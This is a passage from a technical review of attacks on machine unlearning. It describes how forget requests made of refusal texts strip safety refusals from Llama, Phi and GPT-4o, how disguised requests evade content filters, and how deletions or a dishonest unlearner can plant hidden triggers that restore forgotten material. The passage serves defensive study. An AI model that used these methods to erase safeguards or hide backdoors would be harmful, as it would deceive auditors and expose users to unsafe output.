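Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, found such pairs using a similar whitened measure to study knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a model. Most overlaps were close to zero, and overlap was weaker in larger models. The pairs with higher overlap were mostly related subjects, such as the Russian writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. In the first layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the top pairs had an overlap of 1.00 and the next highest had only 0.13.

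Hu, Cao and colleagues attribute the exceptions to closely related knowledge, but spelling may also contribute. They read each hidden state at the last token of the name, and in every GPT-J pair with an overlap of 1.00, the two names end in the same characters, as "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" do.

Shared spelling is less likely to explain Li and colleagues' proxies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the spelling of targets and proxies overlapped by only 0.072 on average, and by 0.016 for demographic groups. Their similarity in meaning averaged 0.657, which Li and colleagues call moderate. Without the same figure for random pairs, it is hard to tell how unrelated the proxies were.

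A closer check covered 30 demographic pairs in the layers where the search had found an overlap. The whitened similarity within these pairs was 0.9996 when Llama processed the names alone, but only 0.263 when it processed them inside questions. In the same questions, the similarity between targets and unrelated entities was 0.130. The overlap during actual use was therefore modest, and some of the difference from unrelated entities is to be expected, because the search picked these pairs and layers for their high similarity.

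Realistic data may also cause related concepts to share directions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words in passages of internet text. Words that often occurred together ended up with overlapping directions, so "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". If language models work the same way, many effective proxies will be associated with the target, and a careful reviewer might notice the connection.

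Better evidence supports the broader claim that overlap makes unlearning more damaging. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six 254-million-parameter language models on the same Wikipedia articles. For a share of the training that varied by model, they let biology articles change only a small set of weights, which made the models represent biology more separately from other subjects. They then made each model forget biology.

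For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the most separate representations had about a quarter of the damage to other subjects under a version of gradient difference (GD) and under representation misdirection (RMU). Under a third method, the damage was only about 1.3 times lower, and the difference was within the margin of error. Wybitul and colleagues caution that their training procedure may have changed other properties of the models. They also studied a whole field of knowledge, so their results don't show that unlearning one entity will damage another with similar hidden states.

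*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also changed the representations directly. It separated forget texts from retain texts before trying to forget anything, and this improved the later unlearning.

### Harm to knowledge about demographic groups

The demographic targets come from *Social Bias Frames* (2019), a collection of 44,671 social media posts in which crowd workers identified 1,414 groups that the posts targeted or mentioned. Li and colleagues used the group names and tested only factual knowledge about the groups.

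After the attack, Llama often gave a fluent answer about something else. When asked what "women" refers to, it described a psychological thriller from 2008. When asked what the word would mean in a healthcare or census setting, it produced nonsense. It answered a question about the Hualapai, an Indigenous people of Arizona, with only punctuation. It also incorrectly described how Islam is related to the Baha'i faith.

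These answers could mislead or insult people, and someone who didn't already know the facts might not notice the subtler errors. But they are selected examples from single runs, and the score measures correctness, not prejudice. A model that can no longer define a group will not necessarily make more stereotyped judgments about its members.

Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, measured bias more directly, using honest requests and models that process images as well as text. They invented 4,000 people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, and had models forget people mainly from one group. If wealthy older people ask for removal more often than others, for example, the model may come to associate old age with low wealth. The researchers measured how much predictions about new faces depended on group membership, where 0 is ideal. A variant of NPO scored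 25.2, and their own method, which removes the dominant group's characteristics from the unlearning signal, scored 6.4. The two methods were about equally effective at forgetting.

*Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (Haruna, Dauda and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the label "young woman" was removed from an image classifier, the model was more likely to call young women old than male. In the model's representation, the removed label was closer to the label for old women than to the male alternative. This is only a loose parallel, because the researchers removed one of four possible answers without retraining the model.

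### Superposition-Aware Unlearning Protection

Li and colleagues propose a defense called Superposition-Aware Unlearning Protection. The provider keeps a list of entities that the model must continue to know. When a request arrives, the provider measures the whitened overlap between the requested entities and those on the list, and flags every listed entity that reaches 0.9 in any layer. The provider then unlearns as usual and afterwards repairs the model by minimizing

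λ_V · L_V + λ_R · L_R − λ_U · L_U + λ_dec · L_dec

L_V is the training loss on the flagged entities, so lowering it restores them. L_R does the same for unrelated entities. L_U is the loss on the requested entities, and its minus sign means the repair raises this loss, making the model forget them further. L_dec penalizes any remaining overlap between flagged and requested entities. The provider chooses the weights λ.

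Restoring a flagged entity may also restore a requested one. If g_V is the gradient of L_V and g_U the gradient of L_U, the repair replaces g_V with

g_V − max(0, (g_V · g_U) / |g_U|²) · g_U

This removes the part of the update that would restore both. For instance, if g_V = (3, 4) and g_U = (1, 0), the repair uses (0, 4).

The next table shows Llama's scores before unlearning, after the attack and after the repair. The last column gives the share of the requested forgetting that the repair undid.

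| Domain and method | Target | Requested entities | Forgetting undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, GA | 0.842 → 0.498 → 0.800 | 0.830 → 0.377 → 0.590 | 47% |
| General, NPO | 0.842 → 0.485 → 0.740 | 0.830 → 0.294 → 0.585 | 54% |
| Biomedical, GA | 0.830 → 0.505 → 0.810 | 0.810 → 0.522 → 0.655 | 46% |
| Biomedical, NPO | 0.830 → 0.442 → 0.785 | 0.810 → 0.463 → 0.620 | 45% |
| Demographic, GA | 0.850 → 0.281 → 0.781 | 0.787 → 0.382 → 0.460 | 19% |
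| Demographic, NPO | 0.850 → 0.314 → 0.751 | 0.787 → 0.367 → 0.460 | 22% |

The repair restored most of the target's lost score in every case, but in the general and biomedical tests it also undid about half of the forgetting. On Qwen, the score on the requested entities changed less, by between −0.051 and +0.075, but Qwen had forgotten less to begin with, so there was less to undo.

A simpler defense is to test the model on every protected entity after unlearning and repair the ones whose scores have dropped. Li and colleagues tried this on Llama with NPO. In the general-knowledge test, it restored the target's score to 0.797 but raised the requested entities' scores to 0.745, so the model relearned most of what it had forgotten. Asking only for a definition missed 25% to 35% of the entities that the overlap test had flagged, and asking all three questions missed 5% to 18%. Some of these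 may not be real misses, because a flagged entity isn't necessarily damaged.

The tests favor the defense in one respect, because the screening was bound to flag the targets. The protected list contained every target, and the provider used the same overlap measure and threshold as the attacker. An attacker could choose a subject that isn't on the list, or use proxies just below the threshold.

Small requests are also technically harder to screen, because the provider can't invert C if it is estimated from fewer entities than the hidden state has dimensions. A short list or a single request doesn't contain enough entities. Estimating C from a large sample of ordinary text would solve this, and Hu, Cao and colleagues estimated their covariance from Wikipedia.

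### When the provider has to honor the request

Li and colleagues assume that the provider can't refuse a legitimate request, so it must remove an entity for one person and keep the model accurate about the protected entity for everyone else. In the Llama general-knowledge test with GA, the score on the protected entity is 0.498 after unlearning. Repairing the model raises that score to 0.800, but it also raises the score on the entities the provider agreed to remove, from 0.377 to 0.590. If one of those entities were a private person, the model would again be able to answer many questions about them.

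The provider should at least repeat its removal test after the repair, because an earlier test would overstate how much the model has forgotten. The provider could also give more weight to L_U, or protect fewer entities when a request concerns private data, but either choice may leave more of the damage unrepaired. Knowing the requester's motive would not help much, since an honest request for the same entities would cause the same damage.

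Filtering answers about the requested entity would avoid damaging the target, but this works only if the provider is required to stop the model from revealing the information rather than to erase it.

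## Experiments that remove a model's refusals

A forget request can remove a behavior as well as knowledge. Before releasing a chat model, developers usually give it safety training so that it refuses harmful requests. The model stores this behavior in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so unlearning can make it less likely to refuse, just as it can make it less likely to state a novelist's birthplace.

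### Why refusal can be forgotten

Safety training mostly leaves harmful knowledge in place and makes a refusal the most probable reply. Suppose that a model, asked something harmful, has a 0.95 probability of starting a refusal, 0.03 of starting a helpful answer and 0.02 of starting anything else. If unlearning lowers the logit of the refusal's first token by 5 and leaves the other logits alone, the probability of a refusal drops to 0.11 and that of a helpful answer rises to 0.53. The helpful answer becomes the most probable reply without any training to produce it, because it was already the second most probable.

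The change can be small because refusal depends heavily on how a reply begins. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) describes earlier findings that safety training often works mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, and that models with and without it differ less as the reply gets longer. To find the tokens involved, *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compared Qwen 2.5 7B with its safety-trained version on harmful questions and selected the 50 tokens on which the two models' confidence differed most. It proposes constraining such tokens during later fine-tuning.

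A request to forget refusals should do almost nothing if the standard is a model retrained without the submitted texts. Those texts may not be training data, and the retrained model would go through the same safety training and still refuse. The loss of refusal is therefore collateral forgetting. But fine-tuning methods use the forget set as a sample of what the model should stop producing, whether or not the model ever trained on it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) calls removing the influence of particular training data "untraining" and keeps "unlearning" for removing a behavior that the texts illustrate, such as giving harmful answers. The same procedure removes refusals if the texts illustrate refusing.

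A provider that unlearns whatever it receives has no safeguard against outsiders submitting refusals as text to forget. *From Anchors to Supervision* recommends that the provider write the forget set itself, which prevents such submissions.

### Results on two small models

In *Refusal Is Not an Option*, presented at USENIX Security in August 2025, Song, Kim and colleagues tested requests of this kind on Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. The requester has only black-box access and doesn't know which unlearning method the provider uses.

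The researchers tried gradient ascent (GA), negative preference optimization (NPO), task-vector subtraction and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model to prefer one text over another, and here the preferred texts came from Wikipedia. To measure the damage, they gave each model 300 harmful prompts and had Llama Guard, a safety classifier, label the replies. The table shows the percentage labeled unsafe. Utility is the average score on five tests covering general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, factual recall and fluency.

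| Method | Llama: unsafe replies | Llama: utility | Phi: unsafe replies | Phi: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.3 | 55.3 | 5.0 | 59.4 |
| DPO | 61.3 | 54.6 | 77.3 | 57.6 |
| NPO | 67.0 | 53.9 | 75.7 | 58.5 |
| Task-vector subtraction | 32.0 | 55.3 | 25.0 | 57.0 |
| GA | 42.7 | 54.8 | 35.0 | 59.1 |

Under NPO, Llama's rate of unsafe replies rose from 7.3% to 67.0%, while its utility fell by only 1.4 points. NPO's push weakens too late to give much protection here. In the example above, the refusal's first token has fallen to about an eighth of its original probability. If the rest of the refusal is unchanged and β is 0.1, NPO still pushes at 89% of GA's strength, even though the helpful answer is already the most probable reply.

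On a second set of 4,948 harmful prompts, DPO raised Phi's rate from 0.4% to 77.4%. The paper calls this a 193.5-fold increase, but the multiple is large mainly because the original rate was close to zero. The paper's average increase of 61.8 times for Phi is large for the same reason. On the 300 prompts alone, Phi's average increase across the four methods was about 11 times, similar to Llama's average over both sets.

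Llama gave more unsafe replies in all ten categories of harm. The rate was consistently high for malware and lower for hate, harassment and violence. Song and colleagues think this difference may reflect uneven coverage in the original safety training.

They also disguised the requests as legitimate ones, and at least 93% of the disguised texts passed each content filter they tried.

A provider could detect this damage more easily than a hidden trigger word. The utility tests miss it because they contain no harmful prompts, but a standard set of a few hundred such prompts would expose a jump from 7% to 67%.

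### Broken text counted as harmful

Some of the GA results are inflated. After GA, the models often answered harmful prompts with broken text, such as one repeated word, and Llama Guard labeled much of it unsafe. Song and colleagues inspected the flagged replies by hand in the worst cases and found that 48.6% of Phi's were broken. Excluding those lowers Phi's rate in the table from 35.0% to 18.0%, still well above the original 5.0%.

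The correction for broken replies matters more for disguised requests. In one test on Phi, Llama Guard labeled 67.7% of the replies unsafe, but 95.1% of those were broken. The other unsafe replies made up 3.3% of all replies, less than before the attack. GA had stopped the model from refusing but had not made it give useful answers. Song and colleagues give no count of broken replies for Llama's 42.7%, so that figure may also be somewhat too high.

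The broken text appeared only in replies to harmful prompts, and utility stayed close to its original level. Song and colleagues suggest that this is a local form of GA's usual instability, in which the model malfunctions on prompts that require the refusals it has lost. For a provider, this is still a failure, since a user who asks something dangerous gets nonsense instead of a clear refusal.

A readable reply that Llama Guard classifies as unsafe may not be useful to a criminal, because a 3-billion-parameter model can get the details wrong. The rates therefore measure the loss of refusal better than they measure the danger of the answers.

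### Fewer requests and honest requests

The main experiments used about 500 forget texts for each model. With only 50, the rate of unsafe replies still rose about fivefold on average. Song and colleagues also sent a series of requests with 30 texts each, and the damage tended to build up from one to the next. After seven requests, task-vector subtraction had ruined Llama, with utility scores of 18.5 and 28.1 in the two versions of the test. They left GA out of these experiments because it produced broken replies.

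A provider that compares each new model only with the previous one may see a series of small, acceptable changes and miss how they accumulate. Comparing every version with the model from before the first request would show the total change.

A provider might instead process many people's requests in one batch. To simulate this, Song and colleagues mixed the malicious texts with passages from the Harry Potter books, which stood in for honest requests. Even with ten honest texts for each malicious one, the rate of unsafe replies still rose 6.2-fold on average. Adding honest texts made the attack stronger when task-vector subtraction was used on Llama.

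The researchers tested small numbers of malicious texts and heavy dilution separately, so these results don't cover a single attacker among many honest users. When they added honest texts, the model still trained on all of the roughly 500 refusals. The honest texts also came from a single series of novels, whereas real requests would concern many subjects.

Honest forget requests can also change how often a model refuses. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters extra safety training and then made them forget fictional authors from TOFU. They tested 24 combinations of model, safety training (two kinds) and unlearning method (NPO or representation misdirection, RMU). The rate of harmful replies rose in nine combinations and fell in fifteen. Across all 24, it fell by about one percentage point on average.

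Individual results varied widely, with the largest rise being 11.4 points, for Gemma 2 2B under NPO. Without the extra safety training, NPO raised the same model's rate from 56.9% to 80.8%. These rates are high partly because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one of the six starting models had answered harmfully, so the figures aren't comparable with Song and colleagues'. Each combination also comes from a single training run. Still, a request to forget fictional novelists can apparently make a small model refuse fewer harmful prompts, so a provider has reason to test refusals after every unlearning run.

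### The test on GPT-4o

Song and colleagues also tried the attack on a commercial model, GPT-4o, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The service offered DPO, so they used it once in its ordinary form and once in a way that approximates NPO. On the 300 harmful prompts, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 7.7% (23 replies) to 17.0% (51 replies) with ordinary DPO and to 16.7% with the NPO approximation.

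OpenAI checked the training data before fine-tuning and the model afterwards, and the attack passed both checks. The data check rejected three known types of harmful fine-tuning tested for comparison. Fine-tuning on harmless data barely changed the rate, so the rise is unlikely to be a side effect of fine-tuning in general. Song and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's checks screened mainly for harmful instructions and missed the danger in texts consisting of refusals.

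They attribute the smaller effect on GPT-4o mainly to OpenAI's safeguards on replies while the model is in use, and partly to the limited choice of training settings. GPT-4o may also have been harder to change than a model with 3 billion parameters. The experiment can't separate these causes, because outsiders can't switch the safeguards off.

The test imitates an unlearning service, but the customer supplies more than an unlearning requester would. According to OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* guide, the training data consists of prompts and pairs of responses, so the customer chooses both the replies to discourage and the replies to prefer. A requester would supply only the forget set.

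The more important difference is who uses the altered model. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) describes the product as a way for customers to make custom versions of the model for their own applications. The researchers weakened the refusals of their own copy, and ordinary ChatGPT users were never exposed to it. A real unlearning service would give everyone the altered model. The GPT-4o test therefore shows that a large provider's automated checks once accepted data that weakens refusal, but not that an outsider could change the model the public uses.

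Researchers will soon be unable to repeat the test. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027. It plans to shut down GPT-4o in its API eight days later.

### A classifier for requests that contain refusals

Song and colleagues propose screening forget texts with a classifier that recognizes refusals. They trained BERT, a small language model, on refusals and on ordinary texts such as Wikipedia summaries. They also trained a second version that included disguised examples, made with different material than the attack used.

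The second version caught an average of 92.7% of the malicious texts aimed at Llama. It caught all the undisguised refusals and 84.7% of the texts in the hardest disguised set. The first version caught only 70.1% in its worst case, so the disguised training examples helped considerably.

The classifier did better on the requests aimed at GPT-4o, catching at least 97.7% of the texts in every set. In two of the four sets, fewer than ten texts got through, which is below OpenAI's minimum for fine-tuning. In the other two, after training on the texts that got through, the model gave unsafe replies 8.7% of the time, only three replies more than the original model. GPT-4o's refusals were easier to recognize because they varied less. Its 517 refusals had 56 different wordings, while Llama's 509 had 345. A provider can't assume the same recall for its own model.

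A recall of 92.7% is less reassuring when requests can be repeated. If someone submits 500 malicious texts, the classifier misses about 37 on average, or about 77 at its recall on the hardest set. In the open-model experiments, 50 texts were enough for a fivefold rise, and the effects of successive batches of 30 accumulated. A second and third submission could therefore do serious damage even though the classifier stops most of the texts in each.

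This estimate may be too pessimistic. Texts that escape the classifier may contain weaker traces of refusal and do less harm, and Song and colleagues retrained only GPT-4o on the remaining texts. The provider would also have flagged about 463 of the 500 texts, and deleting those while processing the rest would ignore the best available evidence of an attack. It would make more sense to hold all of a requester's texts once several have been flagged, though an attacker could respond by using many accounts.

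Song and colleagues don't report how often the classifier flags honest requests. If it flagged 1% of them, and one request in 1,000 were malicious, about 92% of the flagged requests would be honest. People may well want to remove emails or customer-service records that contain polite refusals, and these look more like a model's refusals than a Wikipedia summary does. Wrongly flagging an honest request matters especially where the provider has a legal duty to act on it. Other ways of screening requests have similar trade-offs.

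### Refusals lost in other areas

The requests in Song and colleagues' experiments covered many kinds of harm at once. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) found that even when a request targets refusals in only one area, it can remove them in others. The title refers to emergent misalignment, an effect seen in earlier experiments in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

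In these experiments, the developer removes the refusals on purpose. Mushtaq and colleagues wanted a way to adapt a model to a particular use with little compute, such as a medical chatbot that has to discuss subjects other models avoid. They used NPO to make Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B unlearn refusals about either cybersecurity or physical safety, then measured refusals in seven areas. They stopped training before the score on a sample of MMLU subjects fell by 3%.

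The table shows the results when the researchers targeted physical safety. Each cell gives the percentage of refusals in the original model, then after unlearning, then after unlearning with a retain set intended to limit the damage. For bias and toxicity, the researchers also counted a reply as a refusal if a judging model found it free of bias or toxicity.

| Area | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
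| Physical safety (target) | 94.0 → 36.6 → 40.9 | 98.0 → 18.3 → 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 → 10.0 → 69.5 | 93.0 → 13.0 → 55.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 → 39.5 → 56.5 | 100 → 62.0 → 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100 → 96.5 → 94.0 | 100 → 71.0 → 83.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 → 16.7 → 26.0 | 41.7 → 33.3 → 37.5 |
| Privacy | 28.0 → 9.5 → 18.0 | 32.0 → 25.0 → 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 → 16.7 → 33.3 | 35.0 → 7.0 → 12.3 |

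Mistral's refusals about cybersecurity and physical safety each fell by 57 points, although the forget set contained only refusals about physical safety. MMLU scores fell by only 1.1 points for Mistral and 0.2 for Qwen. In one example, a user asked the altered Qwen model which of two friends, a Buddhist and a Muslim, was a religious extremist. The original model had declined to label either friend, but the altered one suggested that the Muslim friend might be stricter.

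Removing refusals about cybersecurity had less effect on refusals in other areas. Mistral's refusal rate on physical safety fell from 94% to 64%, but Qwen's fell only from 98% to 91%. Refusal rates in most other areas changed little.

Mushtaq and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap inside the original model. For each target area, they computed the main direction in which the model's hidden states varied on prompts from that area, then compared it with the hidden states for prompts from the other areas. In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction most resembled the physical-safety prompts, while the physical-safety direction overlapped broadly with all the other areas. These overlaps match the areas where refusals disappeared, and the same kind of overlap spreads damage between facts. But the comparison covers only two target areas and one layer, which the researchers chose based on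 earlier work.

A competing explanation is that refusal is largely one mechanism. Mushtaq and colleagues cite evidence that a single direction in the hidden states controls refusal across many subjects. Weakening that direction would reduce refusals everywhere, which fits the physical-safety results but is less consistent with the cybersecurity results, where most areas were hardly affected.

Fine-tuning the models on harmful answers caused a similar spread, so the effect is not unique to unlearning. On Qwen, fine-tuning usually did more damage outside the target area than unlearning did. Mushtaq and colleagues also measured something narrower than what is usually called emergent misalignment, since a model that stops refusing is more dangerous but not necessarily malicious.

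Qwen also kept refusing after it lost its usual refusal wording. When the researchers trained only LoRA's added weights, the model often refused in computer code. Asked whether to put a fork in a wall socket, it produced a web server's "403 Forbidden" page. It complied only after they trained all the weights. A test that checks only for familiar refusal phrases would have counted the LoRA attempt as a success.

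### Keeping refusals during unlearning

To keep the loss of refusals from spreading to other areas, Mushtaq and colleagues added a retain set of refusals from those areas and ordinary harmless instructions. This fully restored Mistral's refusals about cybersecurity but recovered only about 30% of what it had lost on bias. Qwen recovered about half of what it had lost on cybersecurity, a fifth on bias, and nothing on privacy. The abstract says the method can "largely, if not fully" restore the lost behavior, which is generous. The paper's discussion calls the results mixed.

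Meng and colleagues protect earlier safety training differently, by penalizing unlearning when it reverses that training's effect on the model's hidden states. At each relevant layer, they find the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Let a be the signed distance that safety training moved a prompt's hidden state along this direction, and b the signed distance that unlearning then moves it. The training objective adds a penalty only when a and b have opposite signs, and this penalty grows with the square of their product.

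The researchers tested the penalty on four cases in which honest unlearning had undone between 22% and 70% of the benefit of safety training. With the penalty, unlearning removed none of that benefit, and the models kept at least about 97% of the intended forgetting. The researchers chose these cases because the conflict between forgetting and safety was clear, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would work in general.

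Neither group tested its method on a forget set of refusals submitted by an outsider. The provider's retain set would then also contain refusals, so the retain and forget losses would work against each other. The model might keep refusing and the request would fail, which is what the provider should want. But the outcome would depend on the relative weight of the two losses, and a provider that increases the weight of the forget loss until its removal test succeeds could still erase the refusals.

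## Experiments that plant triggers or false answers

Padded forget sets, proxy entities and submitted refusals all remove something from a model. An attacker might also want to add something, such as a trigger that produces a chosen output or a false answer to a particular question. Unlearning is poorly suited to this because a forget request specifies what to remove but not what should replace it. In most of the successful experiments, the attacker therefore controlled more than the request, usually part of the training data or the unlearning procedure.

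### Triggers planted in image classifiers

In *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* (AAAI 2024), Liu, Wang and colleagues planted triggers in image classifiers by asking for pictures to be deleted. The attacker had supplied between 10% and 50% of the training pictures, could read the model's weights and knew which unlearning method the provider used.

In the first version of the attack, all of these pictures were genuine. The attacker searched jointly for a small set of their own pictures to delete and a faint pattern that would make the altered classifier assign any picture to a chosen class. The search had to balance keeping the classifier accurate on ordinary pictures, making the pattern work, and deleting few pictures. The table gives the results for a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 91.0% accurate before unlearning.

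| Training pictures supplied by the attacker | Training pictures deleted | Accuracy on plain pictures | Triggered pictures put in the chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 87.1% | 72.3% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 83.5% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

Even in the smallest of these attacks, the attacker had to supply 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and ask for about 1,050 to be deleted. The more successful versions also lowered the classifier's accuracy by up to 12 points, which a provider would probably notice.

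It is also unclear how much the deletions contributed. The comparison experiment deleted random pictures and used a random pattern, and its success rate was about 2%. But a faint pattern optimized against a classifier can often fool it without any deletions. A better control would have tested the optimized pattern on the original classifier.

The second version of the attack gives clearer evidence. The attacker chose the trigger pattern in advance and added it to up to 1% of the training pictures, all correctly labeled and from the target class. With 1% of the pictures altered, the trigger worked 37.4% of the time before unlearning. It worked 58.4% to 86.3% of the time after the attacker's chosen deletions, depending on how much data the attacker had supplied, and at most 31.2% of the time after the same number of random deletions. The trigger was the same in both cases, so the choice of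 deletions caused the difference.

Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who could only query the classifier. This attacker supplied 40% of the training data, trained an imitation of the classifier on its answers, and used the imitation to plan the attack. Success rates ranged from 22.3% to 64.8% without altered training pictures and from 49.1% to 77.3% with them.

Retraining did not stop the attack either. SISA, one of the methods tested, divides the training data among several separate models and retrains only those that used the deleted pictures. The attack with altered pictures still did better than random deletions. The altered pictures remain in the training data, and a fully retrained model would learn from them too, so this harm isn't collateral forgetting.

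### Deleting only unaltered pictures

*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes a stronger attack in which the forget set again contains only unaltered pictures. The attacker must still tamper with the training data first, about 5% of it in the experiments.

Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to label pictures with a nearly invisible pattern as ships. They add the pattern to some pictures of ships and some of dogs, and leave all the labels correct. During training the classifier gets conflicting evidence, so it learns only a weak link between the pattern and ships. The attacker then asks the provider to forget ordinary pictures of dogs. As the classifier loses its knowledge of dogs, the competing link between the pattern and dogs disappears, and the classifier starts to label pictures with the pattern as ships.

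Across four image datasets, the trigger worked 26.5% to 28.3% of the time before unlearning. Afterwards it worked 47.6% to 94.2% of the time, depending on the dataset and on which of five unlearning methods the provider used. With gradient ascent (GA), the rate was 47.6% for handwritten digits and between 78% and 85% for the other three.

These classifiers were weak to begin with. The CIFAR-10 classifier was 70.8% accurate, compared with 91.0% in the earlier study, and the one for STL-10, a similar collection with larger pictures, reached only 39.6%. The requests also seem to have removed much more than one person's pictures. Under one method, accuracy on the forgotten pictures dropped to zero in all four collections, whereas a classifier retrained on other pictures of dogs would still recognize most of the deleted ones.

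*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* reports a success rate of 83.3%, against 45.0% for the earlier attack. The comparison looks uneven because the 45.0% figure matches a result that Liu and colleagues obtained by altering 0.5% of the training pictures, a tenth of the share altered in the newer attack.

*From Anchors to Supervision* cites this attack when it warns that auditing submitted texts may not be enough. Defenses that look for tampering in the trained classifier did little better. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a pattern that sends every picture to one class, never identified the true target class. The most effective defense makes the classifier less sensitive to small disturbances of any kind, but the trigger still worked 57% to 71% of the time.

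*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* adds a control for attacks that use camouflage samples to keep a trigger dormant. Without the camouflage, the trigger was already highly effective before any unlearning. Deleting the camouflage samples activated the trigger much more strongly than deleting their unaltered counterparts. The activation therefore came mainly from removing what the classifier had learned from the camouflage, rather than from the unlearning update itself.

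An outsider is unlikely to supply 5% of the text used to train a large language model. These attacks would be more realistic against a model that a company fine-tunes on a small set of its customers' data.

### A language model that only seems to have forgotten

In Shang and colleagues' attack on language models, the party doing the unlearning is dishonest, so no malicious forget request is needed. Whether the trigger brings back the forgotten material depends heavily on where it appears in the prompt, which the researchers attribute to attention sinks.

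A transformer processes each token by combining information from that token and the ones before it. In one attention unit, the result at position i is

o_i = Σ_j A_ij · v_j

Here v_j is a list of numbers that carries information from position j, and A_ij is the attention weight, or how much of that information position i takes in. The weights for each position i add up to 1. The first few tokens of a prompt often receive a large share of the attention even when they mean very little. These tokens are called attention sinks.

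The tampered model has to respond in opposite ways to two prompts that differ only in the trigger. A trigger at the start of the prompt occupies the positions that later tokens attend to most, so it can affect how the model processes the whole question. Shang and colleagues compared attention before and after tampering and found that attention to the trigger's position increased markedly when the trigger came first, but much less when it was in the middle.

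The next table shows how much this mattered for a 7-billion-parameter model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books with negative preference optimization (NPO). The knowledge score measures how well the model answers questions about the books, and the verbatim score measures how closely it reproduces their text. The trigger was the phrase "current year: 2025".

| Model | Knowledge, plain prompt | Knowledge, with trigger | Verbatim, with trigger |
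|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.8 | 46.3 | 99.7 |
| Honestly unlearned | 23.9 | 23.9 | 0.0 |
| Tampered, trigger at the start | 24.4 | 55.5 | 90.7 |
| Tampered, trigger in the middle | 29.7 | 30.0 | 1.5 |
| Tampered, trigger at the end | 37.9 | 17.5 | 0.5 |

The trigger raised the knowledge score only when it was at the start of the prompt. At the end, it lowered the score from 37.9 to 17.5. The same happened with a row of exclamation marks and with the phrase "step-by-step", so the position mattered more than the wording.

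The order of the tokens alone doesn't seem to account for this result. Each token can take in information only from itself and earlier tokens, so a trigger at the end can't influence how the model processes the question before it. That would favor early triggers even without attention sinks. But when Shang and colleagues planted ordinary triggers, without any unlearning, the success rates were similar in all three positions.

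They also tested the explanation by blocking all attention to the first eight tokens while running the tampered model. With the trigger present, the verbatim score fell from 90.7 to 0.14 and the knowledge score from 55.5 to 40.8. The score on material the model was meant to keep fell only from 60.5 to 58.0. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the trigger begins at the second token. Blocking those positions stops the rest of the prompt from attending to the trigger, which would disable it whether or not attention sinks were important.

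The attack's effectiveness varied with the material. The table below gives the knowledge score for books and news, and the percentage of correct answers for hazardous biology. RMU is representation misdirection.

| Forgotten material and method | Original model | Honestly unlearned | Tampered, plain prompt | Tampered, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, NPO | 45.8 | 23.9 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
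| Books, RMU | 45.8 | 18.7 | 27.5 | 44.8 |
| News, NPO | 63.7 | 56.6 | 51.8 | 58.9 |
| News, RMU | 63.7 | 54.6 | 42.1 | 43.7 |
| Hazardous biology, NPO | 67.1 | 22.8 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Hazardous biology, RMU | 67.1 | 30.5 | 31.6 | 58.1 |

The attack worked best in cases such as RMU on hazardous biology, where the tampered model was hard to distinguish from an honestly unlearned one until the trigger appeared. With RMU on news, however, the trigger raised the knowledge score by less than two points. The news results are hard to interpret because honest unlearning had removed little knowledge for the trigger to recover.

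The attacker added triggered copies of 10% of the examples in the forget set. On the books, the attack still worked with 5%, but only with an extra training term that Shang and colleagues designed. This term keeps the size of the v_j at the first positions close to their size in an untampered model. Without it, the tampered model also forgot less on plain prompts, which might have revealed the tampering.

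A regulator who tests such a model with plain questions would conclude that the unlearning had succeeded. Shang and colleagues recommend that evaluators also try forgotten questions with a range of possible triggers, and that publishers of unlearned models report whether they did so. Because of the position effect, evaluators could concentrate on triggers at the start of the prompt. A company that runs the model behind its own fixed instructions might disable the trigger by accident, since its instructions would come first. That would not help against someone who downloads the weights and controls the entire prompt.

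Such a person may not need a trigger, since further fine-tuning can often bring forgotten material back. The trigger makes recovery easier and lets the publisher tell selected people how to recover the material. The experiments tested only triggers at a fixed position, in models of about 7 billion parameters with published weights.

### Wrong answers with convincing reasoning

An attack published in April 2026 comes closer to planting a false answer through forget requests. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* describes an attacker who poses as an ordinary user and chooses deletions that make a reasoning model answer certain questions wrongly. The written reasoning must also support the wrong answer, because a reader would notice a contradiction between them.

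Simulating the unlearning for every possible forget set would take far too much computation, so the researchers used gradient matching, which estimates the effect from gradients. Let J be a measure of how likely the model is to produce the attacker's false reasoning and wrong answer on the target questions. Its gradient g_J is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise J fastest. When the provider applies GA to a training example i, the weights move a small step η along the gradient g_i of the loss on that example. The change in J is approximately

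η · (g_J · g_i)

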